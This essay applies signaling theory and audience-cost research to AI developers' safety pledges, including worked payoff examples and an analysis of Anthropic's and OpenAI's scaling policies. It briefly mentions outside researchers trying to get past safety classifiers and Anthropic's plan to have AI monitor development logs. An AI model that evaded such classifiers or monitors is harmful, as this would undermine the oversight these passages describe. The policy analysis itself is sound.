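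Sunk costs work even less well here. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 105, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to gain 100. Any sunk cost high enough to put off the aggressive government would therefore also put off the restrained one. Sunk costs could work for the island because the strong defender gained more from being believed than the weak one did, whereas here the aggressive government gains more than the restrained one.

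Intentions can also change. A sincere president may leave office, or may find domination more tempting once it is within reach. In the model, if domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, the rival will attack once it sees more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. Companies face a similar problem whenever they change managers or owners.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its word. This penalty wouldn't depend on whether voters were angry. But if the assets came back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and break its promise afterward. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country instead. Americans could still use the chips remotely, and the host country could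 seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and an aggressive government might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest therefore consider making a breach impossible instead of expensive, for example with AI systems that reliably refuse to help with one. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, and a rival would struggle to verify that the United States had no other AI systems.

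They conclude that the promise would be hard to make credible if the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain the advantage and wanted to use it. A rival that doubted either point would need only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking, and several weaker measures together might provide that.

AI companies are usually in a less extreme position. A company generally remains subject to courts and regulators however much it earns, so its audiences can still punish it. It can also normally keep selling its models without making a safety pledge, whereas the government in Patell and Guest's model has to convince its rival or face a war. Because companies have that option, a penalty can sometimes separate honest companies from dishonest ones.

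### A worked example

This example is the reference's own, and its numbers are invented. A company is deciding whether to pledge not to release a model that crosses a danger threshold. If the pledge is believed, the company gains R, which it keeps even if it later breaks the pledge. Its next model will cross the threshold with probability q = 0.3.

An honest company would never release such a model. It therefore gets R if it makes the pledge and 0 if it doesn't. An opportunist would earn G = 20 by releasing the model, but if it had pledged not to, the breach would become public and cost it A. Its average payoffs are as follows:

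| Opportunist's choice | Payoff | If R = 4 | If R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no pledge | qG | 6 | 6 |
| Pledge and break it | R + q(G − A) | 10 − 0.3A | 16 − 0.3A |
| Pledge and keep it | R | 4 | 10 |

If R, the gain from being believed, is 4, the opportunist never wants to keep a pledge, because it can get 6 by not making one. It will bluff as long as the average penalty, 0.3A, is less than R. Once A exceeds R/q, or about 13.3, it stops pledging, and only honest companies still make the promise.

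If R is 10, the opportunist would rather pledge and keep its word than not pledge. It bluffs if A is below 20, which is what it would earn from the release, and keeps its word if A is higher. In the second case, the pledge still doesn't show which companies are honest, but every company that makes it will keep it. The switch between these two patterns comes where R equals qG, which is 6.

A penalty of 15 would therefore stop the bluffing if being believed were worth 4, but not if it were worth 10. Rewarding pledges generously makes them more attractive to companies that don't intend to keep them. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising rival could keep some precautions in place however well the rival behaves, because this reduces the gain from pretending. A regulator could likewise keep some oversight in place whatever companies promised. If that lowered the value of being believed from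 10 to 4, a penalty of 15 would be enough to expose the opportunists.

But an opportunist that has been exposed can still release a dangerous model. With R at 4 and A at 15, it makes no pledge and releases one 30 percent of the time. With R at 10 and A at 20, no company does. Identifying the companies that make no pledge may be enough for a regulator that can restrict them, but a regulator without that power needs the larger penalty.

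In this example, a sunk cost does not distinguish the honest company from the opportunist. Suppose companies have to spend money to be believed but face no penalty for a breach. With R at 4, the honest company will spend up to 4. The opportunist will too, because its chance of profiting from a dangerous model is the same whether or not it pledges. If the law let only trusted companies release models without inspection, the opportunist would gain 4 from the pledge plus an average of 6 from dangerous releases. It could then outspend the honest company, much as the aggressive government could in Patell and Guest's model.

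A reducible cost can separate honest companies from opportunists. Suppose pledging requires a company to spend 6, of which 5 comes back only if the company means to keep its promise. The money might go on testing that an honest company would have needed anyway and that an opportunist has no use for. With R at 4, an honest company that pledges gets 4 − 6 + 5 = 3, which is more than 0. An opportunist that pledges gets 4 − 6 + 6 = 4, which is less than the 6 it would get without pledging, so it doesn't pledge. If R were 10, it would get 10 by pledging, so it would pledge.

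An escrow account screens out opportunists less well, because the refund depends on what the company does rather than what it intends. The opportunist gets its 5 back in the 70 percent of cases where the model never crosses the threshold. This raises its payoff to 7.5, so it pledges after all. To deter it, the deposit would have to be more than 11, with all but 1 refundable.

These results assume that every breach becomes public. If outsiders discovered only half of them, the two critical penalties would double, to about 26.7 and 40. The results also assume that the company keeps everything it gained from being believed. If customers left after a breach and took all of that gain with them, the loss would count toward A and, with R at 10, would supply half of the penalty needed. The example also holds R fixed, although audiences that noticed a lot of bluffing would presumably value pledges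 less.

The opportunist also knows in advance what a release would earn, but a real company might not. Suppose that A is 25 and a company pledges sincerely because it expects G to be 20. If G turns out to be 30, it will break the pledge. The result also depends on q, the probability of crossing the threshold. If q were 0.1 and R were 4, making no pledge would be worth only 2, so even an opportunist would pledge, and its pledge would be a bluff whenever A was below 20.

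Finally, the example assumes that a pledge costs an honest company nothing, which Yoder's argument gives good reason to doubt. Suppose that an honest company would lose 5 on average from false alarms and sales lost to rivals. With R at 4, it would no longer make the pledge. An opportunist that planned to ignore the pledge would avoid those losses and would still sign as long as A was below 13.3. Only opportunists would then make the pledge, at least until audiences realized this.

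### Who could punish a company?

The example uses a single number for A, but a company has several audiences, which differ in what they see and in what they can do about a breach.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The published pledge, the product and news coverage | Buy from someone else, or not renew a contract |
| Investors | Accounts and public disclosures, and private briefings for some large investors | Sell their shares, refuse new funding or press for new management |
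| Regulators | Public information, and whatever the law or an agreement entitles them to see | Investigate, impose fines where the law allows, or tighten the rules |
| Staff | Internal test results and discussions about release, depending on their role | Resign, refuse to do the work or report the breach |
| Rivals | Released models, which they can test, and industry gossip | Recruit the company's staff and customers, or drop their own pledges |
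| Press | Public documents, interviews and leaks | Publicize the breach, so that other audiences can respond |

Staff are often the first to know about a breach, but one engineer's resignation does little damage to a large company. Regulators can do far more harm if they find out, which some voluntary commitments would help them do. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). These included sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, paying outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. A company that keeps these promises makes it easier for others to tell whether it is keeping the rest.

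The press can inform people who have the power to fine a company or cancel its contracts, though it can do neither itself. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates self-interested developers and users, with media coverage that can damage a developer's reputation. Coverage sometimes led developers to make safe products that users were willing to adopt. It didn't when the information was too unreliable, or when following the news or making products safe cost too much. The simulation doesn't measure how real customers behave, but it suggests that bad publicity changes a company's behavior only if people can trust the reports and have time to read them.

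Rivals may respond to a breach by copying it. When one AI company weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). If they do, customers who dislike the breach have no better alternative, and the first company faces a smaller penalty.

An audience also has to want to punish the company. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters care about consistency between words and deeds, they should punish both a leader who backs down from a threat and one who breaks a promise not to act. Yoder is more doubtful, because voters often value toughness and may not mind when a leader abandons a promise to an adversary. Customers and investors can hurt a company badly, but they may be similarly forgiving, or even glad that it broke its word, because customers may want the new model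 as soon as possible and investors share in the profits from releasing it.

Even a heavy penalty for breaking a pledge won't make the pledge more credible to people who don't know about the penalty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* makes this point about threats between states, and it applies equally to companies. Suppose a developer's best engineers would all resign if it released a dangerous model. That might be enough to stop the release, but a legislator who didn't know they would resign would have no more reason to trust the developer's pledge.

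## Do audiences punish broken commitments, and do costly signals persuade?

So far the penalty for backing down has been a number in a model. In the first version of the island example, where 40 percent of challengers could be deterred, a penalty of 0.53 stopped weak defenders from bluffing. Political scientists have asked voters to judge hypothetical presidents and searched the records of past crises to find out whether real penalties exist and how large they are. They have also tested whether people who receive a threat care what the sender stands to lose. Most of this work concerns threats of war, so it bears on AI companies' promises only indirectly.

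### Judging an imaginary president

A leader who expects voters to punish an empty threat will avoid making one, so the heaviest penalties may never appear in historical data. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments about a hypothetical crisis. Americans read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbor. Some then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that he had threatened to send troops but sent none when the invasion continued.

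No Americans fought in either story, so the two presidents differed only in what they had said. Respondents thought less of the one who had made the empty threat. Tomz randomly varied the invader's type of government, motives and military power, and the American interests at stake. Respondents penalized the empty threat under a wide range of conditions, and penalized it more when the president had escalated further before retreating.

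In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The president who backs down has both threatened war and broken his word, and some voters may dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger call the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost.

In an invented example, 60 percent of voters approve of a president who stays out and 40 percent approve of one who threatens and retreats. If 12 points of that 20-point gap are punishment for making the threat, the president loses them even if he carries it out. Only the other 8 points give him a reason to keep his word. The 12-point belligerence cost works like a sunk cost, because he incurs it as soon as he makes the threat. Hawkish voters tend to worry more about inconsistency and dovish voters more about belligerence, so the same speech can tie one leader's hands much more tightly than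 another's.

A penalty for backing down commits a leader only if it exceeds everything he would lose by following through, so measuring the penalty alone can't show whether a threat is credible. A president whose approval would fall to 40 percent if he backed down, but to 35 percent if he went to war, would still have a political reason to back down. Trager and Vavreck (2011) noted in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but hadn't compared them with the political damage of going to war. They therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

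### Breaking a promise to stay out

Safety pledges are promises of restraint, whereas Tomz's president threatened to act. The closest evidence comes from *Backing Out or Backing In? Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which tested whether voters also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In 1861, for example, Abraham Lincoln declared in his inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, but by July his army was fighting in Virginia.

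Levy and colleagues used Tomz's scenario and divided 2,226 people into six groups of about 370. Four groups read about a president who either promised to stay out or threatened to intervene, and then either kept his word or did the opposite. The other two groups read about the same two reversals, but the president said new information had changed his mind.

The president lost support both when he threatened war and backed down and when he promised to stay out and then fought. This partly supports Tomz over the explanation that voters dislike belligerence. A president who promises peace and then fights is no more belligerent than one who threatens war and then fights, so a dislike of belligerence gives voters little reason to prefer the one who kept his word.

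But the president lost more support for failing to carry out a threat than for intervening after promising to stay out. If the same holds for companies, experiments on threats will overstate the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. An important difference between the two cases is that sending soldiers to war burdens the public much more than releasing a product does.

### Excuses that work

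Leaders who go back on their word usually explain why. In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz published an experiment in which the president could say that new information had made retreat the wiser choice. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports that an earlier version of the study found that this explanation made audience costs "shrink dramatically". The president's ability to control what the public learned early in the crisis mattered most.

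In Levy and colleagues' survey, respondents rewarded the president for dropping a threat if the president cited new information. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that people punished Donald Trump for empty threats regardless of party, but that he could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest.

Real leaders have many excuses for backing down. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Snyder and Borghard list several others. A leader can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a concession on some other issue has made action unnecessary. He can also take a minor step, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics, and claim to have carried out the threat.

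Audience cost theory may still be true despite these results. As Snyder and Borghard say, it just applies to fewer cases if leaders can easily escape the costs by claiming that circumstances have changed. That excuse also has to be believable. Nobody contradicted the president in Levy and colleagues' survey, but the opposition and the press may do so in a real crisis. Sometimes the excuse is true, and a public that punished every change of mind would push its leaders into wars that no longer made sense.

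AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than outsiders do, so they can easily excuse a broken commitment by citing new information that others can't check. But Levy and colleagues found that this excuse helped the president less when he broke a promise to stay out of a conflict than when he dropped a threat. This modestly supports the credibility of safety pledges, which are also promises of restraint.

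### Real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They chose cases that favored the theory, with either clear ultimatums or domestic politics that seemed to fit it. The most convincing evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case of this, and their subtitle, "A Penny, Not a Pound", reflects their view that the audience costs of empty threats are small.

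Snyder and Borghard focus mainly on four crises. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum, yet they classify it as a case in which a democracy backed down and its public did not punish the leader. In the Iran hostage crisis, the public did punish the American president. China stood firm against India in 1962. The Soviet Union gave way over Cuba the same year, as the theory predicts, but they think other explanations fit the evidence better.

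Even when voters punish a leader who retreats, they may object to the retreat itself, not the broken threat. When Britain and France confronted each other in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British public was furious with France, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing Prime Minister Salisbury to stand firm. He then made it harder for himself to back down, apparently tying his hands on purpose, by publishing his government's uncompromising diplomatic letters. But giving way would have hurt him politically even if he had kept the letters secret.

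Snyder and Borghard give four reasons why audience costs seldom matter.

- Leaders avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open. Earlier research on twentieth-century crises found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the leader did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
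- Voters care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat, so a leader who stays silent in the face of an insult may also pay for it.
- Authoritarian opponents do not think about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. Quek quotes him as saying it is hard to find any in which audience costs "played much of a role at all".

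For AI companies, the most worrying of these findings is that audiences mainly enforced commitments they already agreed with. Customers who want the newest model, like voters who never wanted the war, would then have little reason to punish a developer for breaking a promise not to release it. Staff who joined because of the promise would have more reason to punish the developer, like voters who wanted to fight.

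### The missing punishments

The usual reply is that effective audience costs would prevent the punishments historians are looking for. In the island example, fear of a high enough penalty stopped all bluffing, so a historian would find no punished leaders there. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made this selection argument in 2001. It also applies to a 2000 study by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco, which found that democratic leaders did not suffer additional punishment for backing down.

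Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters, but think this reply goes too far. A penalty can influence a leader only if the leader runs some risk of facing it. Some leaders do abandon their threats, and historians can see what happened to them afterward. Even in crises where nobody backed down, historians can look for signs that a leader worried about voters, or that the opponent took those worries into account.

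Still, the leaders who abandon their threats are probably those with the least to fear from doing so. Their experience would then understate the audience costs that other leaders would face. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) likewise argues that studies of real disputes tend to underestimate audience costs.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to avoid the problem by modeling the choices that lead states into disputes and estimating a separate audience cost for each country from how disputes unfold. They found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its opponent expects it to stand firm and is more likely to give way. This differs from the simple version of the selection argument, in which leaders with demanding audiences avoid disputes. The estimates depend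 on the model and would be misleading if states stood firm for reasons it leaves out.

Surveys have the opposite bias. Snyder and Borghard suspect that they exaggerate audience costs, because respondents have just read about the broken threat, whereas real voters may hardly notice it among other news. Respondents can also disapprove of an imaginary president without consequence, while a real voter may have to choose between a leader who broke a threat and an opponent whose tax policy they strongly oppose.

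The true penalty therefore probably lies between what surveys suggest and what historians have found. Sawada and colleagues, citing a review by Hoshiro and a meta-analysis by Tang, both from 2026, find substantial evidence consistent with audience costs, but much less evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit a leader. If so, real leaders may often be like the defender in the version of the island example where two-thirds of challengers could be deterred. Ruling out bluffs there would have required a penalty above 1.02, but the penalty was capped at 0.6. A threat or promise backed by such a weak penalty deserves more trust than cheap talk, but not full trust.

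### Why voters would punish at all

Punishing a leader can't undo a retreat. If backing down was the best choice available, voters should be relieved, and if it was a mistake, removing the leader doesn't correct it. Voters may thus face their own time inconsistency problem. They want other countries to believe their leader's threats, which requires those countries to expect voters to punish a retreat, but voters may no longer want to punish the leader after one happens.

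Punishment makes more sense if it improves later outcomes. In an explanation Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith developed in 2002, a country needs a reputation for honesty to negotiate, and a leader caught bluffing damages that reputation. Voters can help repair it by replacing the leader.

Smith had suggested in 1998 another explanation, that backing down is a sign of incompetence. Suppose that half of all leaders are competent, and that competent leaders abandon 10 percent of their threats while incompetent ones abandon 40 percent. A leader who abandons a threat then has a 20 percent chance of being competent. A randomly chosen replacement has a 50 percent chance, so voters do better by replacing the leader even if they don't care about honesty.

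Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that the penalty voters impose on leaders depends on what voters can find out. Voters want to remove leaders whose policies they would reject if they knew as much as the leader does. But they have to learn about those policies from politicians, who may mislead them for political gain, and from media that may be mistaken or biased. This implies that elections alone can't create a reliable audience cost, because voters also need decent information.

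The evidence on why audiences punish broken commitments is mixed. In Tomz's survey, 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who thought he was incompetent for misjudging the situation lowers the figure to 61 percent. Most were concerned about the country's reputation, while a minority objected to dishonesty in itself. Levy and colleagues also found that an important reason for punishment was concern about whether others would believe future American promises, and that doubts about competence mattered less consistently.

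In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) questioned whether earlier experiments supported the reputation explanation. They argued that the scenarios mixed different causes of disapproval, including inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence.

Which excuses work depends on why voters punish leaders. If voters are looking for signs of incompetence, new information should clear a leader completely, because a competent leader would have changed course too. If they are worried about the country's reputation, new information helps only if foreigners also accept the explanation. Excuses had a large effect in the experiments, which fits the competence explanation better, although respondents mostly talked about reputation. People may well have several motives, or may not know exactly why they disapprove.

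### What the other side believes

Costly signals also have to persuade the people who receive them. In a study published in 2016, Quek had people play signaling games with real stakes, online and in a laboratory. He randomly gave some senders more resolve than others. The resolved senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost to back up their threats, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to give way when a sender had paid than when he hadn't. In theory, the cost, 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, was high enough that all the resolved senders would pay it and none of the others would.

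Costless threats also deterred a surprisingly large share of receivers in these games, 51 percent online and 56 percent in the laboratory. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found more support for costly signals in 2018. They used written scenarios instead of games, and found that both sinking costs and tying hands made threats more believable.

Neither study could show how much a signal has to cost before people believe it, because each compared a costly signal only with a costless one or with none. Quek tested several levels of cost in four experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat,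 from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A sunk cost of 10 raised the rating by 0.85 compared with no cost, and a tied-hands cost of 10 raised it by 0.46. Both differences were statistically significant. Ratings were slightly lower with a cost of 2 of either kind than with no cost, but chance could easily explain this.

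Quek links the weak effect of small costs to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Respondents knew X could have chosen a cost as high as 10, so they may have wondered why it stopped at 2. The same signal might have seemed more impressive to people who had never seen the scale.

The evidence for installment costs is weaker. A cost of 10 produced a higher rating than a cost of 2 (p = 0.040), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. But the difference from no cost at all, which is the most important comparison, was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Quek thinks people may discount costs the sender has yet to pay. They may also doubt that the sender will keep paying.

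Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels, by 0.93 at a cost of 2 and by 1.84 at a cost of 10. In this experiment, X recovered the full cost if it carried out its threat, and Quek suggests that this may seem an especially convincing reason to follow through. People also tend to take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, so having paid might make X more determined.

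This result is less decisive than it looks because, as in the island example, a fully refundable cost gives the sender the same reason to fight as an equally large penalty for backing down. Respondents also found the two about equally believable at costs of 2 and 10.

The results for these two signals differ mainly because the costless versions received different ratings, 4.45 for tied hands and 3.11 for reducible costs. Both versions described a threat with no cost attached, so the wording probably influenced the answers. The experiment provides good evidence that a small refundable cost persuades people more than no cost, but little evidence that a refundable deposit persuades them more than an equally large penalty for backing down.

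In Quek's tied-hands experiment, respondents read exactly what X would lose. In real life, they would have to work this out for themselves. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada tested whether people can do so, using a sample of 1,404 Americans. In their scenario, Country A wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighboring country. Some respondents read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that he made no threat. They then guessed whether the people of Country A approved of him.

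Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points if Country A was a democracy and 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, not a statistically significant difference. The threat also raised the share who thought an attack was likely, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Fearon expected democracies to be better at tying their hands, but these respondents saw no such advantage.

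The expected drop in approval suggests that people who are threatened can imagine how the threat could hurt the sender politically. This may not be why they found the threat believable, because it might have frightened them even if they never thought about voters in Country A. Asking people about a leader's approval also directs their attention to his domestic audience, which they might otherwise ignore.

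Leaders may not think like survey respondents either. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that a sample of elite decision makers responded to costly signals much as the general public did. But Yarhi-Milo had reported in 2014 that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Fearon used Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban Missile Crisis as one of his examples to introduce audience costs, but Trachtenberg found that Khrushchev did not seriously take American domestic politics into account.

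## How far do AI developers' published pledges tie their hands?

Respondents in the survey experiments knew exactly what the president had promised and what he did next. Outsiders trying to hold an AI developer to a pledge have less information. The company wrote the pledge, can usually rewrite it, and knows far more than they do about whether it has kept it. The penalty for a breach therefore depends on the wording of the pledge as well as on how much people would mind.

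### What an audience needs before it can punish

An audience can punish a breach only if four conditions hold.

- The pledge has a specific trigger, so that people can agree on when it applies.
- Outsiders can see whether the company has broken it.
- The company has little power to revise or reinterpret the pledge once keeping it becomes inconvenient.
- Some audience is willing and able to impose a cost.

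A pizza shop that promises delivery within thirty minutes or your money back meets all four conditions. The clock starts when you order, you can see when the pizza arrives, the shop can't change the terms while you wait, and you can refuse to pay. If the shop promises only "prompt delivery", you can't show that a slow delivery broke the promise.

A company faces the penalty only if all the conditions hold, so the average penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the chance of each condition. Take the opportunist from the earlier example that gains 10 from being believed and keeps its pledge only if it expects a penalty above 20. Suppose the penalty for a proven breach is 60. There is an 80 percent chance that everyone agrees the trigger was met, a 50 percent chance that outsiders then discover the breach, and a 70 percent chance that the company hasn't already changed the text. The average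 penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 60 = 16.8, so the company breaks its pledge. If the chance of discovery were 80 percent, the average penalty would be 26.9 and the company would keep its pledge, even though its audience would punish a proven breach no more severely.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. For each of several dangerous capabilities, it lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, the more demanding standards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should meet. For example, a developer whose AI could automate AI research should make a strong argument that even a malicious insider couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats the industry standards as a goal but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

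This promise is weaker than the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. The remainder is in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in one scenario, where it has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

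In another case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. The remaining clause applies when a competitor has adopted a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily promise to delay.

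Anthropic promises to wait if it is well ahead or if every close competitor is careful. It makes no such promise if a close competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation in the opening example about OpenAI. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it could decide against pausing without breaking its word.

Anthropic would still lose something under the two clauses that do require a delay. If it had a clear lead, it would have to give up some of it, and if its rivals were careful, it couldn't gain by being the least careful. But an outsider would find it very hard to prove a breach. The triggers depend on Anthropic's evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. To show that Anthropic had ended a delay too early, a critic would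 need to know what the company believed about its lead.

Anthropic's promise on simpler chemical and biological weapons ties its hands more firmly. The company says it will "maintain or improve on" its existing protections, whatever competitors do. These include classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust as the first version it deployed. Outside researchers can try to get past the classifiers in the public product, so they would have a fair chance of noticing if the classifiers got much worse. They would be less likely to notice if Anthropic relaxed the security that protects the model from theft.

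Anthropic can change any part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions. The board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, so managers can't rewrite the policy alone. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed, which makes a quiet change harder. But there is no waiting period, so outsiders may first hear of a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

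*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay whose author stresses that the views are personal, not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Many readers nevertheless had the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Ulysses, whose crew had orders to tie him tighter if he asked to be released as they sailed past the Sirens.

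### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

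Anthropic defines twice the normal rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean making it about 81 times more effective in the same period. The multiple is precise, but applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

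When a result falls close to a pledge's threshold, small differences in method can decide whether the pledge applies. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

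Zinner also quotes a document that Anthropic filed on November 10 in preparation for selling shares to the public, in which it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". According to a report dated one day earlier, Anthropic was uncertain but didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress.

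Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because a company that wanted to avoid its own trigger could have waited for better data. The trigger also refers to expected progress, so it can take effect before the danger arrives. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later, and outsiders couldn't check the decision because the forecasts behind it were not fully public.

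Meeting the threshold also doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behavior. It is less clear whether the promises to delay apply. They cover "highly capable" models, and Anthropic had just said that its newest released model probably wasn't one. However, the clause for a company in the lead also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop". Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

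Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording twice earlier that year. In April, it specified that capabilities had to improve twice as fast, so doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough. In July, it ruled out the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Each change excluded a reading that would have made the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and it still declared the threshold met in November. In early November, before that declaration, it was also considering a revision to preserve human control over model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites TechCrunch.

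### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in some ways firmer. OpenAI promises to hold back a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimized the risk, and this promise applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its competitors. Outside experts could also test whether a released model gives novices the kind of help that the biological threshold describes.

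The weak point in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, argues that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it has to be in its safeguards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If testers got dangerous instructions out of a model once in every 200 attempts, OpenAI and a critic could disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the text wouldn't settle who was right.

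OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In that case, "we may adjust our requirements," OpenAI wrote in its announcement, which All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't substantially increase the overall risk of severe harm.

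This clause binds OpenAI more than it may appear to. OpenAI can invoke it only after a competitor has released something, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic's clauses depend on what competitors are about to develop. OpenAI must also admit to any adjustment, so making one secretly would be a breach. A journalist who discovered a secret adjustment wouldn't have to prove that the weaker safeguards were dangerous.

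The condition about overall risk is easier to meet. Once one company has released a model that helps terrorists, a second similar model may add little to the danger, because the terrorists can already use the first. A more reckless competitor makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that relaxing its own safeguards does no additional harm. If every company reasoned this way, one bad release could lead them all to loosen their pledges.

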